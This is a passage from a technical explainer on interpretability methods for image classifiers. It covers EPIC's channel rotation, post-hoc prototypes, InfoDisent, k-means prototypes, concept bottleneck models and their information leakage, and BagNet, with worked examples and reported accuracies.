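To raise the purity, EPIC multiplies the vector in every cell by a square matrix $U$, which mixes the old channels into new ones. It then multiplies the head's weights by the inverse of $U$, which gives $A'=AU^{-1}$. With $v$ as the vector of channel averages over $N$ cells, two lines prove that the predictions stay the same:

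$$\frac1N\sum_{h,w}U\,Z[h,w]=U\Big(\frac1N\sum_{h,w}Z[h,w]\Big)=Uv$$

$$A'(Uv)=AU^{-1}Uv=Av$$

The constants $b_c$ don't change either, so every logit and probability stays the same for any picture. The proof requires only that $U$ has an inverse.

Take a cell with the values (3, 4), a class with the weights (1, 2), and the matrix

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

| | Before | After |
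|---|---|---|
| Cell | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Purity of the second channel | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Class weights | (1, 2) | (−0.4, 2.2) |
| Contribution to the class score | 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 | 0 × (−0.4) + 5 × 2.2 = 11 |

The contribution is still 11, but it now comes from one channel instead of two.

A pure channel need not have a simple meaning, though. High purity shows only that one channel dominates in a cell, and people may have no word for what that channel responds to. If the original channels responded to stripes and yellow, the new second channel is 0.6 times stripes plus 0.8 times yellow. The change can also lower a cell's purity. A cell with stripes alone, (5, 0), becomes (4, 3), and its purity falls from 1 to 0.8. Training therefore has to find a matrix that works well for many cells at once.

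Borycki and colleagues train $U$ either as any invertible matrix or as an orthogonal one, like the matrix above. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles, which limits which patterns can be pure. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 53 degrees apart, so no orthogonal matrix can place each on its own axis, though other invertible matrices can.

### Training the matrix and choosing the channels

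EPIC freezes the classifier and trains only $U$, which for a ResNet-50 contains about 4.2 million numbers. Training lasts 20 epochs and uses only the current prototype pictures. Changing $U$ also changes which pictures activate a channel most, so EPIC selects the prototypes again every two epochs, steadily reducing the number per channel from 100 to 5. On ImageNet, Borycki and colleagues needed up to 16 hours on one graphics card for the larger networks, so "without retraining" refers only to the classifier.

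By the end, EPIC is maximising purity on almost the same pictures it will show the user, so a row of five similar patches is weak evidence that the channel represents the same thing in other pictures. Looking at pictures that activate the channel less strongly would be a better check.

To explain a label, EPIC multiplies each channel's average $\hat v_k$ by the channel's new weight for the predicted class $c$, and displays the channels with the highest scores:

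$$\mathrm{score}_k=A'[c,k]\,\max(0,\hat v_k)$$

For each channel, the user sees a box on the picture beside boxes on the training pictures. The formula sets negative averages to zero because EPIC displays only positive prototypes.

This can hide part of the evidence. A ResNet's original channels are never negative, but the new ones can be. With the matrix above, a cell with yellow alone, (0, 5), becomes (−3, 4). If every cell in a picture were like this, the two new channels would contribute 1.2 and 8.8 to the logit, for the original total of 10. EPIC would give the first channel a score of zero, even though its negative average and negative weight multiply to a positive contribution. The full list of products describes the head exactly, but the short list shown to the user does not, so it helps to print the share of the logit that the short list covers.

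### Many exact explanations

The 2 by 2 example used for CAM had averages of 1.25 for stripes and 0.5 for yellow, and a logit of 2.25. The same matrix gives a different division of the same logit:

| | First channel | Second channel | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| New channels | −0.28 | 2.53 | 2.25 |

In the first account, two patterns support the class about equally. In the second, one pattern provides all the support and another counts slightly against the class. Both accounts are arithmetically exact, and so is the one given by any other invertible matrix.

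Borycki and colleagues report that EPIC has the same ImageNet accuracy as the original network on all five backbones they tried, such as 80.8% on ResNet-50. This confirms that rounding errors don't reduce accuracy, but a random invertible matrix would normally preserve it too. The evidence for EPIC's particular matrix comes instead from example pictures, user studies and the FunnyBirds benchmark, where EPIC equals the best result for a ResNet-50.

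### An earlier method that splits the class weights

Borycki and colleagues call EPIC the first post-hoc method to use prototypes, but parts of the method are older. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) had already searched for a rotation of the feature space in which each cell activates very few directions. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) presented prototypes for a trained network that also keep its accuracy, and they also claimed to be first.

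Tan and colleagues divide each class's weight vector into a few parts. They factorise the feature vectors of the class's training pictures into $k$ non-negative prototypes $p_i$, much as CRAFT does, and scale these to come as close as possible to the class's weights $a$. A remainder $R$ is left over, which they distribute among the prototypes:

$$a=\sum_{i=1}^k\alpha_ip_i+R,\qquad R=\sum_{i=1}^k r_i,\qquad a=\sum_{i=1}^k(\alpha_ip_i+r_i)$$

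They choose each $r_i$ so that its heatmap is as similar as possible to that of $p_i$. A prototype that highlighted the wing should still highlight it after $r_i$, its share of the remainder, is added. Because the parts add up to the original weights, the predictions don't change.

The remainder can contain most of what separates one class from another. Suppose two species have the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the factorisation gives each the single prototype (1, 1). The best scaling for both is 1.5. For the cell (3, 4), the scaled prototype contributes 10.5 to each species' score, and the remainders contribute 0.5 to the first and −0.5 to the second. The first species scores higher, 11 to 10, only because of the remainders, even though the prototype supplies nearly all of its score.

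Something similar happens in a real network. With three prototypes per class, a ResNet-34 classified 75.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly when the remainder was included, but only 16.4% without it. Using ten prototypes per class raised the accuracy without the remainder to 28.4%. Based on these accuracies, the last step appears to supply most of the information that distinguishes the classes, and the prototype's original meaning may not describe that information. Tan and colleagues present the step as a refinement that makes the prototypes more discriminative.

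The prototypes locate body parts well. With a ResNet-34 on the CUB bird dataset, 62.3% of them marked the same part consistently across pictures, compared with 53.3% for TesNet, the best of the earlier prototype networks on that measure. But a heatmap that stays on the wing doesn't show which property of the wing the added weights respond to. EPIC avoids a remainder by keeping as many new channels as old ones, so it has 2,048 prototypes to choose from instead of three per class.

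### InfoDisent replaces the head

InfoDisent also keeps the backbone, but trains a new head. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, apply an orthogonal matrix to each cell, as EPIC can. They then replace the average over each channel with a sum of two extremes. For the values $K$ of one channel, the new pooling is

$$\mathrm{pool}(K)=\max(\mathrm{ReLU}(K))-\max(\mathrm{ReLU}(-K))$$

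If a channel has the values 4, 1, 0 and −2, its average is 0.75, and the new pooling gives 4 − 2 = 2. Changing the 1 to a 3 would raise the average but leave the pooled value at 2. At most two cells per channel can affect the score, so InfoDisent can show exactly which cells of the feature map the head used.

The new head's weights must be non-negative. *SIDE* (2025), which builds on InfoDisent, describes these weights as a score sheet that turns the presence of each prototype into class scores. The negative extreme can still provide evidence against a class, because multiplying it by a positive weight lowers the class's score.

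This head computes something new, so its predictions can differ from the original ones. Borycki and colleagues list these ImageNet accuracies in percent:

| Backbone | Original network | EPIC | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.4 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| Swin-S | 83.7 | 83.7 | 81.4 |

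On ResNet-50, at least 13 of every 100 test images must have changed from a correct label to a wrong one. Struski and Tabor worked on both InfoDisent and EPIC, so the low figures are unlikely to come from a careless rerun of an unfamiliar method. Accuracy falls much less on ConvNeXt-L and Swin-S, and the InfoDisent paper reports a drop of only 0.1 points on another transformer, MaxViT.

The new head sometimes improves accuracy on fine-grained images. Struski and colleagues report 79.5% for InfoDisent on a ResNet-50 with uncropped bird photographs, compared with 78.7% for the original network. On dogs, InfoDisent scores 86.6% and the original network 87.4%. In either case, InfoDisent's explanations are true of the new classifier but may not be true of the original.

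The channels don't always become more independent, either. Struski and colleagues measured the correlation between channels in 14 combinations of dataset and backbone. It fell in nine, stayed the same in three and rose in two. One of the two was ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet, where the measure rose from 3.0 to 8.7 even though accuracy held up well. Struski and colleagues also acknowledge that training the head requires the whole dataset, and that a decision doesn't reduce to a fixed number of prototypes.

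### An ordinary CNN as a self-explaining model

Boubekki and Clemmensen go further and prove that an ordinary convolutional network with average pooling and a linear head already is a self-explaining model. They define such a model as an encoder, a comparison between its features and a set of prototypes, and a simple step that turns the similarities into scores. Write $h_r$ for the feature vector in cell $r$, $R$ for the number of cells and $a_c$ for the weights of class $c$. Leaving out the constants, the logit is

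$$\Big(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}h_r\Big)\cdot a_c=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}(h_r\cdot a_c)$$

The left side is the usual description, in which the network averages the features and then classifies. On the right, the network measures each cell's similarity to a prototype $a_c$ with a dot product, then averages the results. The two sides are equal, so the network fits the definition with one prototype per class.

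This is the same algebra that makes CAM exact, and it is mainly useful for showing how little the definition requires. A prototype should resemble examples of its class, and a class's weight vector usually doesn't. Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the cosine similarity between each class's weights and the features of its pictures in a ResNet-34. It was 0.51 for the CUB birds, 0.48 for handwritten digits and 0.46 for STL10, a small collection of everyday photographs. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees.

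The mismatch is unsurprising because training only requires the weights to put each class on the correct side of a boundary, which they can do without pointing towards the class's pictures. The weights can also contain negative numbers, which a ResNet's final features can't, so a class's "prototype" may be a vector that no patch could produce. Adding more weight vectors per class didn't help in preliminary experiments, where one vector came to dominate each class.

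Boubekki and Clemmensen also draw a map by dividing each dot product by the squared length of the class's weights, which is meant to make the values comparable across classes. With this scaling, a class with a lower logit can have a brighter map. For the cell (3, 4), a class with the weights (1, 2) contributes 11 to the logit sum and gets a map value of 11/5 = 2.2. A rival with half the weights, (0.5, 1), contributes only 5.5 but gets a map value of 5.5/1.25 = 4.4.

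### Finding prototypes with k-means

Their remedy for the poor prototypes comes from Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, who introduced a method called KMEx. It keeps the backbone, computes the averaged feature vector $v$ of every training picture and uses k-means to sort each class's vectors into a few clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a prototype. A new picture gets the class of the nearest prototype:

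$$\hat c(x)=\text{class of }\arg\min_k\lVert v(x)-p_k\rVert$$

KMEx shows the user the training pictures closest to the winning prototype. Because it compares averaged vectors, each prototype represents a kind of whole picture, such as a sparrow on a branch, and showing which parts were similar requires a separate heatmap.

The new prototypes lie much closer to the data. With one per class, their cosine similarity to the class's own CUB pictures was 0.93, and with five it was 0.87. The accuracy hardly changed:

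| Test accuracy (%) | Digits | STL10 | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-34 | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| k-means, five prototypes per class | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4 | 72.7 | 66.4 |

Boubekki and Clemmensen trained the ProtoPNet in the last row themselves. Its 66.4% accuracy on the birds is well below the accuracies Chen and colleagues published, so the table is better evidence that k-means preserves accuracy than that k-means beats a well-trained ProtoPNet.

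The two heads can have similar accuracy and still classify some pictures differently. Suppose the original head classifies a picture as species A if it has more stripes than yellow, and as species B otherwise. The k-means prototypes are (6, 2) for A and (2, 3) for B, and the original head classifies both correctly. It also classifies a picture with the averages (3, 2.5) as A, but that picture is much closer to B's prototype. An explanation based on the nearest prototype would therefore explain why the picture is B, although the original head's answer was A.

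Gautam and colleagues write that KMEx "is not a post-hoc explainability method per se", because it produces another model. Boubekki and Clemmensen nevertheless call the same procedure a post-hoc explanation. Under the definitions used here, KMEx is a low-compute way to build an inherently interpretable head.

Gautam and colleagues also found that many prototypes in other self-explaining networks never contribute to a prediction, a problem they call ghosting. A long list of prototypes can therefore overstate how much of a model's reasoning the user can see.

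### What remains of the distinction

The theorem and EPIC both make the distinction between post-hoc and inherently interpretable less clear. Without changing the downloaded ResNet-50, a reader can describe it as a self-explaining model with 1,000 poor prototypes or, after EPIC's training, as a sum over 2,048 purer ones. Both descriptions are of the same computation, and only its last steps are described in a new way.

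Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that the "black-box nature" of these networks is not inherent and that reinterpreting their operations can mitigate it. Their conclusion is convincing for the head, which was already easy to understand. But the backbone still turns 150,528 pixel values into the feature map by steps that neither description explains. If the network had learned to recognise a bird species from JPEG compression, as ProtoPNet did in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, EPIC could display a row of wings without revealing the fault.

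The same is true of ProtoPNet, whose backbone is just as opaque. But ProtoPNet's training shapes the features so that comparisons with prototypes produce the label, while EPIC has to work with whatever features the network already has. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit, since no later step can find good prototypes for an object if the network has no distinct features for it.

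For a user, a more practical question is which classifier the explanation describes.

| Method | Head | Predictions | Each prototype is |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Original, rewritten | Unchanged | A mixture of channels |
| Tan and colleagues | Original, split into parts | Unchanged | Part of a class's weights |
| Class weights as prototypes | Original | Unchanged | All of a class's weights |
| InfoDisent | New | Can change | A mixture of channels |
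| k-means | New | Can change | An average of similar pictures |

Justifying a past decision requires one of the first three options. Someone who is free to choose a new classifier can consider all five, and should compare the old and new heads' labels on each picture as well as their overall accuracy.

### Other networks and other tasks

EPIC's proof depends on the averaging and the linear head. A nonlinear layer between the two would generally prevent $U^{-1}$ from cancelling $U$. Swin-S, a transformer that averages its patch vectors, qualifies, but a transformer that classifies from a class token doesn't. To apply their method to such a network, Tan and colleagues averaged its patch vectors instead. This gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for the class token, so the prototypes explained a less accurate classifier than the one people normally use.

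EPIC is also limited by needing a dataset of images, even though Borycki and colleagues criticise inherently interpretable models for depending on the original training data. *ProDG* (2026) transforms the channels with an orthogonal matrix, as EPIC does, but synthesises the prototype images with a generative model. This removes the need for a dataset, but a synthetic image shows what the generator can produce for a channel and may not resemble anything in the training set.

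*PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) extended post-hoc prototypes to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Many segmentation networks end in a linear layer that scores each cell separately, without averaging, so the matrix and its inverse cancel within each cell. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the network's overlap with the correct outlines stayed at 85.70%.

PiPS gives a channel a high purity score when its activity is concentrated in a small area, whereas EPIC's measure gives a high score to cells in which a single channel is active. A channel could score well under PiPS by responding to one small spot in every picture and still mix several patterns there. PiPS also picks patches by absolute value, so a patch where the channel is strongly negative can represent the channel, although positive and negative values push the class score in opposite directions.

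Adamczyk and colleagues asked 26 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. On average, they rated the prototypes' similarity to the input picture 3.15, barely above the midpoint, and their consistency with one another 3.56. The matrix preserves the predictions exactly, but it doesn't guarantee that people will find the prototypes convincing.

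## Classifiers that predict named concepts first

Prototype networks show matching patches and leave the user to work out what the patches have in common. A concept bottleneck model starts from names that people chose in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two functions. The first, $g$, gives the picture a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wing". The second, $f$, turns those scores into a class:

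$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The picture can affect the class only through the concept scores, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck". Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to predict its concept. If $f$ is a single linear layer, the explanation is a short sum, like the lender's points table.

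### A bird and one correction

Suppose a network has three concepts and two species, and the photograph shows a goldfinch with its wing in shadow.

| Concept | Score | Goldfinch weight | Yellow warbler weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| Black wing | 0.2 | 3 | −2 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Class score | | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The network predicts "yellow warbler" with a probability of 55%. A birdwatcher notices the low score for the black wing in the explanation and changes it to 1. The goldfinch's score rises to 0.9 + 3 + 1 = 4.9, the warbler's falls to 3.6 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the network now predicts "goldfinch" with a probability of 98%. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. Editing a post-hoc heatmap would not change the label, because the network does not use the heatmap to compute it.

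### Three ways to train it

Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concepts. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

$L_Y$ penalises wrong classes, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

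Koh and colleagues compared the three on the CUB bird images, with 112 attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 knee x-rays. For the x-rays, the network first predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, and then uses them to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3.

| Training | Bird accuracy (%) | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5 | 0.441 |
| Joint | 80.1 | 0.418 |
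| Sequential | 75.7 | 0.418 |
| Independent | 76.0 | 0.435 |

The bottleneck costs nothing on the knees and between 2 and 7 points on the birds.

To test interventions, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent version did best when all ten were corrected, as one would expect, since its $f$ had learned from true values. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and needed to correct several of these groups for a large gain. They call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

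### Converting a trained network

Koh and colleagues' method needs concept labels for the training pictures and retrains the backbone. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave the backbone alone. They learn a concept vector $q_i$ for each concept, as TCAV does, from 50 pairs of pictures that need not come from the original training set. Each concept score is the projection of the picture's feature vector $v$ onto the concept vector:

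$$\hat c_i=\frac{v\cdot q_i}{\lVert q_i\rVert^2}$$

A linear layer then predicts the class from the concept scores, and a penalty during training pushes many of its weights to zero. If the backbone is CLIP's image network, a user can get the vector for a concept such as "stripes" from CLIP's text network instead of from example pictures.

"Post-hoc" here refers only to the timing of the conversion. As with InfoDisent, the new head's explanations apply only to the converted classifier.

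A frozen backbone may not represent the chosen concepts well. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the bird attributes from an ordinary network, 9.3% of the answers were wrong, compared with 3.4% for the independent and sequential bottlenecks. And the list of concepts may simply be too short for the task. If accuracy suffers, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual, a second linear layer that reads the features directly:

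$$s=W\hat c+b+W_r v+b_r$$

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, conversion lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%, and adding the residual raised it to 68.0%. The residual, which has no named concepts, therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that it mainly corrects wrong predictions. It still weakens interventions, as Koh and colleagues had warned about any such side channel. If the residual also responds to yellow, setting "yellow breast" to zero leaves that evidence in place.

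Their claims for medical images are also unevenly supported. They write that eight concepts match the original network on two skin-lesion datasets, but the chance that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on the first and, more sharply, from 0.821 to 0.736 on the second.

### Concept names from a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) removed the need for concept labels. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that identify each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They dropped concepts whose names were long or nearly identical to a class name or another concept's name, as well as concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images.

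CLIP then scored every training picture against every remaining name. The software trains a linear layer on the frozen backbone so that each neuron's scores $q$ rise and fall with CLIP's scores $p$ for one name:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=\frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot\bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar p^{\,3}\rVert}$$

The bars mean that each list of scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cubing makes the strongest matches dominate, because a score of 2 becomes 8 while a score of 0.5 becomes 0.125. Oikarinen and colleagues discard any concept whose similarity on new pictures is below 0.45, then fit a final layer with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The conversion takes at most 20 hours on one graphics card.

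These are the accuracies in percent before and after conversion:

| Method and pictures | Concepts | Original | Bottleneck | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| Post-hoc with CLIP text, CIFAR-100 | 527 | 70.1 | 60.0 | 69.1 |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 112 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Label-free, CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1 | 65.1 | – |
| Label-free, CUB | 211 | 76.7 | 74.3 | – |
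| Label-free, Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6 | 43.7 | – |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 72.0 | – |

Oikarinen and colleagues present their bird result as a large improvement on the post-hoc version, but the improvement comes from the higher accuracy of the classifier they started with. Both papers say they used the same kind of pretrained ResNet-18, but its original accuracy is given as 61.2% in the post-hoc paper and 76.7% in theirs. Each conversion lost 2.4 points.

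The same caution applies to newer results. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, CBM-Suite, reaches 86.7% on CUB, 92.5% on CIFAR-100, 54.6% on Places365 and 81.6% on ImageNet, where an older method, LaBo, scores higher at 84.0%. Much of the progress comes from better backbones. On 100 ImageNet classes, CBM-Suite's best accuracy is 90.1% with a ResNet-50 and 96.1% with a newer backbone, Perception Encoder, while plain linear heads on the same backbones reach 91.3% and 96.6%. The gap between a plain head and a bottleneck can be much wider for scenes. In one Places365 test, a ResNet-50 reached 47.3% with a plain head and 35.4% with the bottleneck. *AnyBottle* (2026) treats absolute accuracies from different backbones as not comparable and reports each model's gap to its own unrestricted teacher, which is more useful for someone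 converting a particular network.

### Leakage

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that the concept scores can contain information about the class beyond the named concepts. Suppose the "black wing" score is usually 0.9 for goldfinches and 0.7 for another species whose wings are just as black. A reader would take both scores to mean that the wing is black, but a final layer with a weight of 20 turns the difference into 4 points, enough to decide the label. The reader would then attribute the label to the black wing, when it actually depended on whatever else made the scores differ.

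Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this by training knee networks with a single concept each. If the score carried only information about the concept, the network should grade about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value. The predictors given true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. The errors of the sequential and independent networks were much closer to those of the true-value predictors.

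Joint training rewards leakage, since any information in the concept scores that improves the class prediction lowers the loss. This also makes interventions less effective. When Koh and colleagues jointly trained a knee-grading network with a very small $\lambda$, replacing its concept scores with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can leak too. They trained a network on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every picture. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. True concept values would have given 50% accuracy, but the scores gave 69%. A score depends on how close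 a picture is to the concept's boundary, so it also reveals something about which digit the picture shows.

In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck had neurons for only two of them. Those two concepts disagree half the time, and the third then determines the label. A predictor given only the true values of the two concepts therefore ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case with a probability of 0.875, counting ties as half. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two neurons must also have carried information about the third concept.

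With enough concepts, the names hardly matter for accuracy. Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, and a linear bottleneck still classified over 85% of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes correctly. They point out that two linear layers in a row collapse into one:

$$W_f\,(W_c\,v)=(W_fW_c)\,v$$

If there are at least as many independent concept vectors as features, the final layer can undo the concept layer and recover the original head, by the same algebra that lets EPIC rewrite a network's head. Limiting the number of weights per class makes this harder. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) found that models using common sets of named concepts were only marginally more accurate on CIFAR-100 than models using the same number of random directions. High accuracy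 after conversion is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts are responsible for it.

### Attempted cures

Independent training does not reward leakage, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only one of the three versions that works as intended. On Koh and colleagues' bird classification task, it is about 4 points less accurate than joint training.

Another approach rounds each score to yes or no before the final layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits these "hard" bottlenecks to Havasi and colleagues. Rounding would turn both black-wing scores, 0.9 and 0.7, into 1 and close that leak. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture much about simple pictures. Ten such concepts allow 1,024 combinations of answers, which can encode the class.

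Mahinpei and colleagues also gave the network a spare neuron for the missing concept, but the neuron didn't reliably learn it. Removing correlations between the concept scores failed as well, because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) limits how many concepts effectively contribute to each class, for example to five. This leaves less room for a code and shortens the explanation. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the decisions in a tree where each node has its own concepts. It proves that a flat bottleneck needs about as many random concepts as there are features to preserve the classes, and that a tree with $m$ nodes needs $m$ times as many. That makes random concepts less useful, but it doesn't rule out leakage through trained scores.

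Tapli and colleagues add a ReLU inside the concept layer so that this layer and the classifier no longer collapse into one. Using random words as concepts then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. Their network scored 85.5% with sensible concepts, so it must still have scored about 60% with random words, where guessing gives 1%. The ReLU comes before the last step of the concept layer, so that step and the classifier still merge into a single linear layer over the hidden values. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of leakage in this model.

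### Recent measurements

Researchers now measure leakage with mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the formula for concept-task leakage:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\Big)$$

$I(\hat c_i;y)$ is the information the predicted concept gives about the class, $I(c_i;y)$ is the information the true concept gives, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. In the digit experiment the true concepts never vary, so they give no information about the class, and any information the scores give about whether a digit is odd or even is leakage. A similar formula compares pairs of concepts.

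*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the average leakage score for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector instead of one number, scored 0.098, and ProbCBM, a probabilistic version, scored 0.108. An energy-based version scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the picture instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. The score also doesn't capture class information that passes through residuals, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes as a direct route around the bottleneck.

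A concept score can also be wrong without any leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied this with artificial pictures of single objects in 36 classes, each defined by a shape, a colour and a texture. They compared the usual trained final layer with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. The first two rows show post-hoc bottlenecks, and the others show methods that use labels for the task's own pictures.

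| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right (%) | Class right, trained layer (%) | Class right, fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained layer hides every failure, because it learns to work with whatever the scores contain. Random mistakes do little harm because they cancel out in training. Consistent ones don't, for example if the labelling program reports a boat wherever there is water. For the large class of models that Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse, the mistakes are harmless if they are unrelated to the features on average:

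$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,v(x)\big]=0$$

Here $\tilde c$ is the program's label and $c^*$ is the true one. The 4% for Grounding DINO, an object detector, probably exaggerates the problem for photographs, since it was trained on natural pictures and the test used geometric shapes on a white background. Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest ranking labelling programs by how strongly their mistakes correlate with the features. That ranking puts Grounding DINO first, despite its result under the fixed rule, so the correlation alone isn't enough to choose a program.

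### From pixels to concepts

Even without leakage, the bottleneck explains only the step from concepts to class. The backbone that turns pixels into a "black wing" score is as opaque as ProtoPNet's.

This is a problem with the bird labels because Koh and colleagues cleaned the attributes by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets that label. A network could recognise a crow by its beak and predict black wings without using the wings, and it would get the concept right on nearly every test picture.

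Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which pixels the concepts depend on. The Integrated Gradients map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of their three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". Independent training had prevented most of the leakage on the knee data, but it didn't help with these concepts. The researchers acknowledge that the maps are uncertain evidence because existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

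Koh and colleagues tested reliance on backgrounds without using saliency maps. They pasted the birds onto new scenes, so that each species had one kind of background in training and a different one in the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each got 48.2% wrong. Several species share each concept, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and any one background is less useful for predicting it. But the bottlenecks got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly twice the share on the original photographs, so their concept scores probably still depended partly on the background.

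SketchXplain, the sketching system by Zhang and colleagues, draws one Grad-CAM map per concept. Its training penalises highlighted pixels far from where the concept should be. This may teach the network to use the right pixels, or it may only move the bright area on the map. Covering that area in the image would help to tell which. Either way, a map for "striped" is as coarse an explanation as a map for a class.

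## Models whose computation is the saliency map

Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks still need a separate saliency map to show where a part or concept is in the image, and that map may be wrong. BagNet and B-cos networks don't need a separate map because their class scores are sums of contributions from locations in the image. Plotting these contributions gives the saliency map.

### BagNet

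Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, made BagNet by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which don't mix in neighbouring cells. Each cell of the final feature map then depends only on a small square patch of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the network averages the scores:

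$$s_c=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}a_c\cdot h(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the $P$ overlapping patches, $h(x_p)$ is its list of 2,048 features, and $a_c$ contains the weights of class $c$.

BagNet's map displays the same sum as CAM, but each of its cells depends only on the pixels in one patch of the image. The map is therefore exact about how much each patch contributes to the class score, as well as how much each cell contributes in the classifier head, but it doesn't show which pixels within a patch are responsible.

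The 33-pixel version of BagNet ranks the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 87.6% of pictures. The 17-pixel version does so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. BagNet processes about 155 pictures per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because it keeps its grids large.

BagNet ignores how patches are arranged. Suppose a wheel patch scores 6 for "bicycle", a frame patch 2, a saddle patch 1 and a background patch 0. A picture with two wheels, a frame, a saddle and one patch of background averages 3, while a picture with five loose wheels and nothing else averages 6. Brendel and Bethge also use the example of five wheels. Parts further apart than a patch can't affect each other's scores, so removing a goldfinch's wing lowers the logit by the same amount whether or not the breast is visible.

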